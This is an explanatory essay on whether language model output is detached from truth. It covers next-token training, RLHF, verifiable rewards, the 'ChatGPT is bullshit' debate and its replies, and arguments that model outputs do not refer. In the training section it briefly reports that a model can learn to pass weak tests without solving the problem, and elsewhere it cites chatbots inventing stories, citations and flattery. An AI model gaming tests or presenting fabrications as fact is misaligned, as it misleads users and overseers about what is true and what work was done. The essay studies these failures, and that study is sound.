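# Whether language models' output is detached from truth, and what that means for epistemic authority

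## How language models produce text, and what truth, reference and authority mean

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them factual questions and often act on the answers, but philosophers disagree about what kind of thing those answers are. Some argue that truth plays no part in producing them, and a few call the output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Others argue that a model's words do not refer to anything. Opponents reply that the words refer much as human words do, that models represent truth internally, and that training and checking can tie output to fact. The dispute affects whether people should accept a claim because a model produced it, and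 who should have a say in the answers models give the public.

### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For simplicity, suppose each word in "The capital of France is Paris" is one token. Given the first five words, a model assigns a probability to every token it could output next. Training reduces a number called the loss, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "Paris". If that probability is 0.95, the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If it is only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

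To score a whole text, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one does this for each token in turn and averages the results. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, over a vast collection of text, so that the loss falls. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train assistants, gives the formula, with a sum in place of the average:

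$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \ln P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers, x for a text from the training collection D, and xₜ for the token at position t. The formula contains tokens and their probabilities, but no term for what France's capital is.

The omission matters when the training text differs from the facts. Suppose ninety-five of every hundred training sentences that begin "The capital of France is" end with "Paris", and five, through jokes or mistakes, end with "Lyon". A model that assigns 0.95 to "Paris" and 0.05 to "Lyon" has an average loss of about 0.20 on the last word. A model that assigns 0.99 to "Paris" and 0.01 to "Lyon" has a higher average loss, about 0.24. Training would therefore push the second model back towards the proportions in the text, even though it is more confident of the right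 answer.

Even so, the most common ending in this example is the true one, because people who write about France's capital mostly know what it is. A network that reproduces the statistics of their writing will therefore mostly output "Paris". Critics of language models tend to stress the formula and defenders where the text came from, but both describe the same procedure correctly.

To generate text, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text so far, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. If the program picks strictly in proportion to the probabilities and "Paris" has a probability of 0.95, it will pick a different token about one time in twenty.

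In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model fitted to the statistics of text should be expected to make some errors even if its training text contains none. Their main example is birthdays. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so there is no pattern to learn, and a date that appears only once in the training text has little effect on the model. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model at this stage of training should be expected to hallucinate (output a plausible falsehood) on at least a fifth of them. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it was known, they got three different wrong dates. France's capital is easier because the training text repeats it so often.

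Kalai and colleagues also argue that models' errors come from fitting the distribution of language at all. They reject the common view that the errors come from producing one word at a time, since human speakers do that too.

### What developers do after the first stage

The stage just described is called pretraining. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

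Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, still using the next-token loss. People then compare answers to the same question and choose the better one, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those choices. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most raters know France's capital and will prefer "Paris" to "Lyon", so the fact has some influence on this training. But raters only compare answers, and as Lambert points out, the one they choose is often not correct; it may just be clearer, safer or less wrong than the other. Experiments are needed to determine how RLHF affects accuracy overall.

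Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human preference with a check that a program can run. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the check is usually a set of tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes factual questions among the suitable tasks, with a database lookup as the check. If the question is what the capital of France is, "Lyon" gets no reward however many texts contain it, so the fact, or at least the database's entry for it, does affect training. But a model can learn to pass weak tests without solving the problem. Right-or-wrong scoring also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing, and Kalai and colleagues blame the same style of grading in standard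 benchmarks for the persistence of confident errors.

Search and other tools bring in information while the model is running. The model outputs a request in a set format, such as a search query. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This helps with questions like "Who is the president today?", which old text can't settle. It also helps with exact calculation, where the model can write a short program and copy out the result. In the running example, a search might return a page that names Paris as the capital, and the model would then predict its next token from text that includes that page. The model still predicts tokens in the same way, but it can now use a source that can be kept up to date, and its answer can repeat the source's errors as well as its facts.

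Specialists disagree about how much these later stages contribute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness what comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Lambert thinks this account fits light further training better than the methods used for the strongest models, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power. For DeepSeek R1, an influential model of early 2025, that share was still only about 5 percent. So "it just predicts the next word" describes pretraining accurately but leaves out part of how an assistant is made. The assistant still produces text token by token, but its training has also rewarded things other than matching human text.

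### Truth, reference and grounding

Calling a language model's output "detached from truth" could mean several different things, and each needs its own term.

A sentence is *truth-apt* if it can be true or false. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon" are both truth-apt, although the second is false. The question "Is Paris the capital of France?" and the request "Book me a train to Paris" are not truth-apt.

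Whether the sentence about Paris is true depends on what its words refer to. *Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. In a geography lesson "Paris" refers to a city, but in a story about the Trojan War it refers to a prince. If the word referred to nothing in a model's output, the sentence could not be right or wrong about the city. A doubt about reference is therefore more basic than a complaint about error rates, because a model can make mistakes about Paris only if its sentences are about Paris.

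*Grounding* is whatever connects words, or the internal states of a person or machine, to the things they are about. Someone who lives in Paris is connected to it directly, through its streets and shops, while someone in Brazil who knows the city only from an atlas is connected to it through the mapmakers and their surveys. Few people would deny that the person in Brazil can talk about Paris. For a model trained only on text, any connection must run through other people's writing, and whether that is enough for its words to refer to things is one of the main points in dispute.

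A source is *truth-tracking* if its statements would have been different had the facts been different. A working thermometer reads 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, and would have read 15 if the room had been at 15. A stopped clock does not track the time even when it is right, because it would have shown the same time whatever the hour. Statements are *truth-indifferent* if they are produced in a way that does not depend on whether they are true, though some of them will be true by luck.

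Whether a model tracks the truth when it outputs "The capital of France is Paris" depends partly on which change in the facts one imagines. If France had moved its capital to Lyon a century ago, the training text would reflect the move and the model would very probably output "Lyon". But if the move had happened this morning, a model without search would keep outputting "Paris" until someone retrained it. The answer also depends on whether one considers the trained network alone or the larger system that includes writers, developers, databases and search engines. People who disagree about truth-tracking may have different cases in mind.

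### Assertion, testimony and authority

An *assertion* is a speech act that presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. A teacher who tells a class that the capital of France is Paris is making an assertion, and the pupils may fairly complain if it turns out to be wrong. An actor who speaks the same line on stage is not asserting it, so a true sentence can appear without anyone having vouched for it.

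*Testimony* is telling someone something to pass on knowledge. A railway clerk who tells a traveller that the Paris train leaves from platform 4 is giving testimony. Assertion and testimony usually go together, but a candidate in an oral exam who names Paris as the capital of France makes an assertion without passing on any knowledge about France, because the examiner already knows the answer.

An *epistemic authority* is a source whose word one has good reason to accept in place of one's own judgement on a subject. For most people, a pharmacist is an epistemic authority on whether two medicines are safe together. A quack whom everybody believes has influence but no epistemic authority, because his listeners have no good reason to believe him. A track record is sometimes reason enough, even for a listener who could not have worked out a reason from the subject itself. Beisbart (2026), in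 *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million of them, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of the predictions are highly accurate, so Beisbart thinks it seems fair to say that people are justified in believing the next one. They can rely on AlphaFold 2 without first deciding whether it asserts anything. However, its record covers one well-defined task, while a chatbot takes questions on every subject.

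Political authority is a right to decide, while epistemic authority gives others a reason to believe. A geographer is an excellent source on which city is France's capital but has no right to choose it. France's lawmakers could move the capital, whether or not they know much geography, and the geographer would then have to correct the atlas. Expertise can be a good reason to consult someone before a decision, but it does not by itself give that person the right to make it.

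Power is *legitimate* when the people subject to it have good reason to accept that it is rightfully held and exercised. A referee appointed under rules that both teams accepted has legitimate power over a football match, but a spectator who seizes the whistle does not, even if the spectator judges offside better. The term is relevant to language models because whoever trains and configures a widely used assistant has some power over what many people come to believe, including on questions that divide the public.

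These terms let us separate two questions. The first is whether the output of language models is detached from truth, either because truth plays no part in producing it or because its words do not refer. The second is what follows for authority: whether such a system can assert or testify, whether it deserves deference, and what would make its influence on public knowledge legitimate. Neither answer to the first question settles the second by itself. A thermometer has no concern for truth and uses no words, yet people are right to rely on it because others have tested it. And even if a model were accurate about every fact it was asked for, the company that controlled it might have no rightful claim to decide what the public should hear.

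## The argument that language models are indifferent to truth

The best-known argument that models' output is detached from truth rests on *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt that came out as a book in 2005. In it, Frankfurt tried to work out how bullshit differs from lying. In June 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applied his answer to chatbots in their paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". People had read the paper more than 400,000 times by the time Times Higher Education published the article *Blind faith tech bros driving cheating say ChatGPT critics*. Other philosophers have since published replies, several of them in the same journal.

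### The liar and the bullshitter

A liar must have a view about what is true. To hide that a shop is shut, for example, he must first believe that it is. A bullshitter needs no such view, because what he wants from his audience doesn't depend on the facts. A visiting politician who tells a crowd that the people make their town wonderful may have no idea whether that is true, and he may not mind whether the crowd believes it, as long as they think he is sincere.

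Bullshit can therefore be true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts or his own beliefs, but must hide "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to when he speaks. Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying because the bullshitter ignores the truth instead of opposing it as the liar does.

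The philosopher Andreas Stokke reduced Frankfurt's account to four conditions:

1. The bullshitter does not care whether what she says is true or false.
2. She does not care what her audience ends up believing about it.
3. She means to deceive the audience into thinking that she isn't bullshitting.
4. Nobody can bullshit and lie in the same act.

Critics have produced counterexamples to all four, but the dispute over language models is mainly about indifference to truth and the intention to deceive.

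Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, uses an example to show why the difference between lies and bullshit matters to a listener. A friend likes people to think he is an insomniac, and always claims to have slept less than he did. If he lies that he slept three hours, a listener who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept, and picked three because it is a low number, the listener can infer nothing about how much he slept.

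### From next-word prediction to bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that designers build language models to produce text that convinces people, not to represent the world. Training adjusts a model to continue text as people would, so its goal, if it has one, is to produce humanlike text.

To get from there to bullshit, they need a definition that could fit a machine. Frankfurt's bullshitter intends to deceive, and they are not confident that a chatbot intends anything. But they notice that some of Frankfurt's own examples lack this intention too. When Fania Pascal was ill, she told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and she was surely not trying to mislead him about how much she knew of the feelings of dogs. The advertisers who associated Marlboro cigarettes with brave cowboys hardly pretended to believe it. So Hicks, Humphries and Slater define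 bullshit in general as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and divide it in two:

- *Hard bullshit* comes with an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- *Soft bullshit* comes without that intention.

A student produces hard bullshit when he hasn't done the reading but tries to sound as though he has. Soft bullshit comes from someone who talks for the sake of talking, without caring or pretending to care whether any of it is true.

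"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is meant to make it convincing rather than accurate. The paper concludes that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth in both cases.

One objection is that a rock also has no intention to convey truths, yet rocks are not bullshitters. "ChatGPT is Bullshit" answers that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or even a book, itself produces text. Its output looks like speech, and its design makes that output persuasive.

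They accept that much of the output is true. People write true sentences more often than chance would, so a true continuation is often a likely one. But human bullshitters also do better than chance, since a little truth makes bullshit more convincing. So on their view, "The capital of France is Paris" is bullshit when ChatGPT produces it, just as "The capital of France is Lyon" would be.

The case for hard bullshit needs more assumptions, as its proponents admit. Developers shaped ChatGPT through something like artificial selection, and some philosophers think that selection can give a thing goals, as it gives a heart the function of pumping blood. If so, ChatGPT's goal is to pass for a normal conversation partner, which would mislead people about what it is. Alternatively, the intention to mislead may belong to a person, such as a student who hands in a generated essay. Undark's *ChatGPT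 Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) had already blamed the designers, arguing that a program bullshits if its creators design it to impress people without taking care that its output is true.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that giving a language model a good database would not solve the problem. If developers train the model on the database, its contents only change the probabilities of words. If the model consults the database while running, it writes its query by predicting words, and it can produce the wrong query or misinterpret the result. They cite tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT was only moderately better at simple mathematical questions when it could use Wolfram Alpha, a program that calculates and looks up facts. Those tests covered one early system, and better software could overturn the results. But they also object in principle, arguing that even when the database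 helps, the model uses it to make its response more convincing and is not trying to pass on what the database contains.

### Three things "truth plays no part" can mean

The claim that truth is not a variable in the process has at least three readings:

- *Training:* the objective that developers train the model on does not mention truth.
- *Internal states:* nothing inside the model tracks whether a statement is true.
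- *Checking:* nothing checks a statement before the system issues it.

Whether a speaker is rewarded for telling the truth, whether she knows it, and whether she checks what she says are separate questions. For example, a tour guide who lives on tips earns more when visitors enjoy her stories, whether or not the stories are true. She may still know which ones are true, because she has read a lot of local history. And whatever she knows, she may or may not look up a date before giving it.

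Hicks, Humphries and Slater don't separate the readings. In a Scientific American article for general readers, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they write that nothing in the modelling ensures accuracy, that there is little reason to think the outputs connect to any internal representation, and that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. They make these three points within a few lines, as if each supported the same conclusion, but different steps of their argument depend on different points.

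The inference from design to indifference depends on a claim about training. That claim is correct for pretraining, where the loss has no term for the facts, but less accurate for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes the right answer part of the objective. The *Scientific American* article mentions a later stage in which people judge whether outputs are sensible speech, but it doesn't discuss rewards for correct answers. A possible reply is that developers can automatically score arithmetic but not most of what people ask. That would be a fair point, but it would limit the claim to some kinds of question.

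Their case against the word "hallucination" depends on internal states. Macbeth hallucinates a dagger because his eyesight, which normally represents the world well, has gone wrong. They argue that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, so its false output isn't a failure of that kind. In the 2024 paper they allow that this would change if ChatGPT had beliefs, meaning internal states that aim to track the truth. False statements that matched those beliefs would be something like hallucinations, and statements that departed from them would be lies or bullshit.

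Evidence that language models have internal states that track truth would count against part of this argument. Researchers have reported "truth directions", patterns of internal activity that differ between true and false statements. Even if those reports are correct, the charge of bullshit could still apply. A tour guide may know which of her stories is true and still tell whichever one earns the bigger tip. Answering the charge would require showing that the internal state also affects what the model outputs, which is roughly what a measure called the "Bullshit Index" tries to quantify.

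The argument about databases starts with whether a model can check its output, then shifts to what the model was trained to do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that a model consulting a database is still only trying to be convincing. If that objection is sound, no amount of checking could help, and a model that gave the right answer every time would still be bullshitting. The word "bullshitting" would then describe the model's aims, and users would learn very little from it about whether to rely on the model.

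### Fisher's repair

Sarah Fisher (2024) thinks that Hicks, Humphries and Slater are broadly right to compare language models to bullshitters, but that Frankfurt's idea applies to models less easily than they suppose. Indifference might be an attitude rather than the lack of one, in which case a thing without a mind couldn't be indifferent. She grants them the looser sense, in which lacking the attitude is enough, but adds that a mindless system may not be able to say anything. Wind in the trees can sound exactly like a person saying "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything, because neither had any intention. If models have no intentions either, they say nothing whose truth they could be indifferent to.

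Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest in a footnote that even if the outputs were strictly meaningless, people could go on talking about them as if they expressed claims. Fisher avoids having to settle whether a model can really assert anything. She argues that a chatbot differs from the wind because its output functions as an answer in a conversation, and developers built it to do this. She therefore defines *mindless bullshitting* without mentioning minds, as issuing propositional (truth-apt) content in reply to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing that content for truth or falsity.

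Fisher's definition excludes requests for short stories, because the user isn't looking for facts. It does cover questions like "What is the capital of France?", and a model that answers by word prediction alone is bullshitting even if its answer is "Paris". Up to this point Fisher agrees with the Glasgow paper. But she defines bullshitting by the lack of a check for truth, so on her definition developers can stop a model from bullshitting by adding one. The system could compare a draft with reference texts before showing it to the user, and remove or flag whatever doesn't match. It could also pass a calculation to Wolfram Alpha, or retrieve a statement from a source instead of generating one.

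In her main example, she asked ChatGPT in October 2023 to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story in which Major fell in at an event in the summer of 1992, photographers caught the accident, and he climbed out smiling. A month later she entered the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that there was no widely known or documented incident of the kind. It seemed to her as if the system had begun to check its possible outputs.

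The second answer is plainly better, but that doesn't show that anything had checked it. Developers might have trained the newer version to be wary of questions with odd premises, and since chatbots pick their words partly at random, two single answers are weak evidence of any change at all. Fisher leaves the cause open, but under her definition the cause determines whether the answer is mindless bullshit. If the November reply came from word prediction after better training, it was just as much mindless bullshit as the invented story about the pond, even though it was accurate. A user who sees only the two replies can't tell how the November one was produced.

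Fisher's standard for a check is also undemanding. The output need not be true and the sources need not be good, just as someone who sincerely repeats a bad newspaper is mistaken and not a bullshitter. Slater (2025), in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, recalls a Google AI summary claiming that Berkeley geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. The claim came from *The Onion*, a satirical website. If the system took it from a page it had retrieved, it was probably not bullshitting by Fisher's standard. She would accept this, since she separates whether a check exists from how well it works. But it means that ending mindless bullshitting would not guarantee much accuracy.

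The listener can also do the checking. Landes accepts that chatbots bullshit, but argues that people can learn from them anyway. He imagines standing bored in front of Monet's haystack paintings and remarking, to sound clever, that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the village and sees that this is right. When he confesses that he was bullshitting, she loses nothing, because she is no longer relying on his word. The same goes for computer code that a user can run, or a moral argument that a user can think through. Checking doesn't help with the insomniac's night, or with anything else that the listener has no way to find out.

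### Tracking the truth without aiming at it

In the Glasgow argument, being indifferent to truth means not aiming at it, but a source can track the truth without aiming at it. A speaking clock doesn't intend to tell anyone the time, yet what it announces depends on the hour. If having no intentions were enough for indifference, the clock would be a soft bullshitter, which can't be right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reasonably answer that the clock's makers designed it to represent the time, but then their argument would depend entirely on what a language model is for, and not on its lack of intentions.

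Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) that the critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and that earlier replies did not fully meet it on its own terms. He draws on philosophical accounts of function, including Larry Wright's from 1973. Roughly, Wright held that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. This counts against the claim that a chatbot's only function is to sound human. If developers keep one version over another partly because it gives more correct answers, then giving correct answers is part of why that version exists. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would find it hard to rule this out, because they appeal to selection themselves when they argue that ChatGPT has the goal of seeming human.

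Writing for a wider audience, Routledge (2025) compares a language model to a compass in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, and this helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is "Juliet", which also makes the sentence true. A model that picks probable words can therefore track truth indirectly, and how well it does so depends on the training data and later training.

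This seems the strongest of the replies, because it doesn't depend on models having minds or on any extra checks. It also shows that models' output isn't bullshit by Landes's own test. We can infer nothing from the friend's "three hours", but we can infer quite a lot from a model's "Paris", because it reflects what people who knew the answer wrote.

The compass comparison also suggests where models will go wrong. A compass is a poor guide to geographic north near the magnetic poles, and probability is a poor guide to truth on subjects that few people have written about or that most writers got wrong. Kalai and colleagues' rarely mentioned birthdays are an example of too little text, and the Glasgow description seems about right for them. If being indifferent to truth means not depending on the facts, a model's output may be indifferent on some subjects and not on others.

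Routledge also argues that the concept of bullshit collapses without a motive. Frankfurt was making a moral point about people who pursue an ulterior purpose without caring whether what they say is true. An actor rehearsing a play and a singer performing a song don't care whether their lines are true either, but they aren't bullshitting. This is a difficulty for the definition of soft bullshit, which requires no motive. It doesn't affect Fisher's version, because nobody asks an actor a fact-seeking question in the middle of a scene. A motive may also exist outside the model, as *Undark*'s argument about designers implies. A company that wanted its chatbot to please customers, and gave little thought to whether its answers were right, would fit Frankfurt's description quite well.

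### Judging the output instead

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan's "Cut the crap" (2025) proposes looking instead at what the model produced and ignoring how it did so. The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt, who defends and extends the idea, sets out Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons in *Output first*, a conference talk from July 2026. Models with further training for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it, yet they still sometimes produce bullshit. The comparison with human bullshitters also treats models too much like people, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, while it is doubtful that a model could care about anything.

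Their remaining complaint is that a theory that classifies all of a model's output as bullshit can't distinguish the outputs that deserve the name from those that don't. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, a user asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and none of the five it lists exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and identifies serious flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit and the review helpful, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both bullshit.

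On Wyatt's own definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He adapts this from the philosopher Florian Cova, who describes a tourist in Nice pointing at a dish on a menu. The waiter calls it the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence, and the tourist gets sardines in oil. An experienced diner could have guessed roughly what was coming from the name, so Cova's example is meant to show that bullshit can track the truth and still be empty. If Cova is right, showing that models track truth, as Routledge tries to do, would not show that all of their output is free of bullshit.

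Wyatt's definition sorts his two cases correctly, but it seems harsh on honest mistakes. A stranger who does her best to give directions and gets them wrong has furthered none of the traveller's aims, so her directions count as bullshit. The definition also doesn't help a user decide whether to trust the list of five articles before looking them up. For that, she needs to know something about how such lists come about. Frankfurt's approach is difficult to apply to machines, but it does address how statements come about.

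### Whether to use the word

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also have practical reasons for preferring "bullshit" to "hallucination". In Scientific American they argue that "hallucination" misleads the public about how the technology works, encourages people to see chatbots as human, and shifts blame away from programmers and users.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reply that "bullshitting" has the same fault as "hallucinating" and "confabulating". All three are metaphors from human mental life, and none, they argue, helps us better understand why a chatbot gets facts wrong. When the paper appeared in *Synthese* in 2026, they asked what anyone would lose by giving up such metaphors. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, is less sweeping. He asks when calling bullshit on a chatbot is a good idea and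 when it might not be, and holds that anyone who does so must first understand how the systems work and be able to recognise bullshit.

Routledge worries about the description's effect in universities. The Glasgow authors hoped it would discourage students from using generative AI, but he cites a 2025 survey in which 88 percent of undergraduates had used it for an assessment, up from 53 percent a year before. He would rather teach students to question particular kinds of bad output, such as flattery or confident explanations with no basis, and thinks a blanket insult makes that harder. His objection is about teaching, so it doesn't show that the description is wrong.

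Slater and Humphries still hold the Glasgow position, and returned to the subject in a two-page note, *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"* (2025). In his October 2025 post, Slater repeats that chatbots produce content with indifference to the truth, but he does not address the objections from Fisher, Routledge or Gunkel and Coghlan. He discusses harms that can occur when a chatbot reproduces its training material faithfully. In July 2025 ChatGPT told him that the words "Beam us up, Scotty" appear nowhere in *Star Trek*, although Captain Kirk says them in an episode of the animated series. Slater suspects that the model picked up the mistake from its sources, or extended a correct statement about the original series to all the others. A researcher who already believed the same thing, and used the chatbot to confirm it, would become more confident in a false belief.

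## The argument that a model's words do not refer to anything

Calling a chatbot's output bullshit assumes that its sentences can be true or false. Some philosophers and linguists deny this. On their view, when a language model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", the string looks exactly like an English sentence, but "Paris" doesn't refer to the city or to anything else. Some of them think this is because models have no contact with the world outside text, and others because models don't intend to say anything.

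### The symbol grounding problem

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know, by following rules for matching one shape to another. Even if his answers were as good as a native speaker's, he wouldn't understand any of them. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, used this case to ask how symbols could mean something to the system that handles them, which is the problem the title names. The marks in a book have meaning only because people know the language, and Harnad thought the same was true of the symbols in any program that works purely on their shapes.

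Harnad's own example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually break the code, as scholars have done with ancient languages, using their knowledge of the world and of what people write about. He thought nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way, even with the whole of Chinese literature to study.

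He proposed that meaning starts with the senses. Suppose a child can recognise horses and stripes by sight and has learned the words for them. If someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can identify the first zebra she sees. Most words could get their meaning indirectly like this, as long as a basic stock of words connects directly to things.

Harnad was criticising programs that follow explicit rules. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and suggested using one to connect names to sensory input. His network would have learned from names paired with that input, whereas a model trained only on text has no sensory input. Mollo and Millière therefore raise the problem again in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) for modern networks, which compute with lists of numbers called vectors.

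### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between forms and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

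Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. When someone says "Open the window!", for example, the intent concerns an actual window. Bender and Koller add that words also have a standing meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next, but this too has to connect to things outside language. A system that has received only expressions has nothing to learn the pairs from.

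Their thought experiment begins with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

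Small talk goes well, because replies about everyday life only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't try the design. But B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that O would fail here, because the task requires matching words to real objects. They also argue that O's earlier replies made sense only because A gave them meaning.

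In December 2019, Bender and Koller sent a message asking for help with a bear to GPT-2, an early language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Nobody would expect that from a current assistant, so the prediction that a system trained on form would give itself away looks much less plausible now. An assistant's training text includes plenty of advice about bears, whereas O, the octopus in their thought experiment, had only two people's conversations. Bender and Koller reply that more text wouldn't help, since people constantly find new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But models can generalise to messages that appear nowhere in their training text, so they don't have to memorise each response.

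The claim about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction. Searle's answers were perfect, and he still understood nothing. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that fluency alone doesn't settle whether words refer. But if a fluent answer about the bear wouldn't show that O understood, a bad answer is weak evidence that O's words lacked meaning. The argument therefore rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, and on their claim that text alone doesn't contain enough information to recover it.

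Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired translations. Bender and Koller accept that if these systems became as accurate as systems trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can answer this way, it is hard to see what performance could refute them.

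### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an argument that doesn't depend on how well models perform:

1. A string has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and beliefs about what it means.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

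To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and naturally take her to be talking about the baseball bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, despite her listeners' interpretation. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, but only if the speaker means tall for his age.

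Many words are less ambiguous than "bat", so the argument needs a further step. Letters have no meaning of their own, and the same string could belong to any number of possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which she is speaking. But in Toronto she couldn't use "boot" for part of a car, because she would have no reason to expect her listeners to understand. The intention can be unconscious, and it is enough that a speaker's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

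Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. In one of their examples, a doctor points at a hospital room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means a patient called Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch has stopped. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time and can fairly say that she followed his instructions. His words had a meaning he didn't intend, which is a good reason to think that intention doesn't fully control meaning. But the doctor did intend to say something, so the example doesn't show that words can have meaning when nobody intends anything by them.

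The second premise is about how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that tokens are often only parts of words, and that a model receives each one only as a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it refers to the animal or the baseball bat. The same kind of network can also process protein sequences or brain scans, and it gets no indication that its numbers stand for words. If Sita explains how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on beliefs about the two places and the trains between them, whereas a model, they argue, has only learned which tokens tend to occur together.

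The point about "bat" is accurate only for the first step of processing. A modern network then adjusts each token's vector according to the words around it. Stone and Stojnić explain that training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, which separates the sporting sense from the loud noise. A model can therefore distinguish two uses of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that telling two uses of "bat" apart isn't the same as knowing which one is about an animal, since any set of vectors is open to many interpretations.

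They support this with another thought experiment, about a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had exactly the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same internal numbers and produce the same outputs. So the outputs don't depend on what the words mean. But keeping the patterns the same is difficult. If people used "Paris" for Lyon and still told the truth, they would write different things about Paris, such as that it lies on the Rhône. The new meanings would have to compensate for one another across the whole language. That may be possible in theory, but ordinary changes in meaning would change the patterns in the text.

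### How people learn from meaningless text

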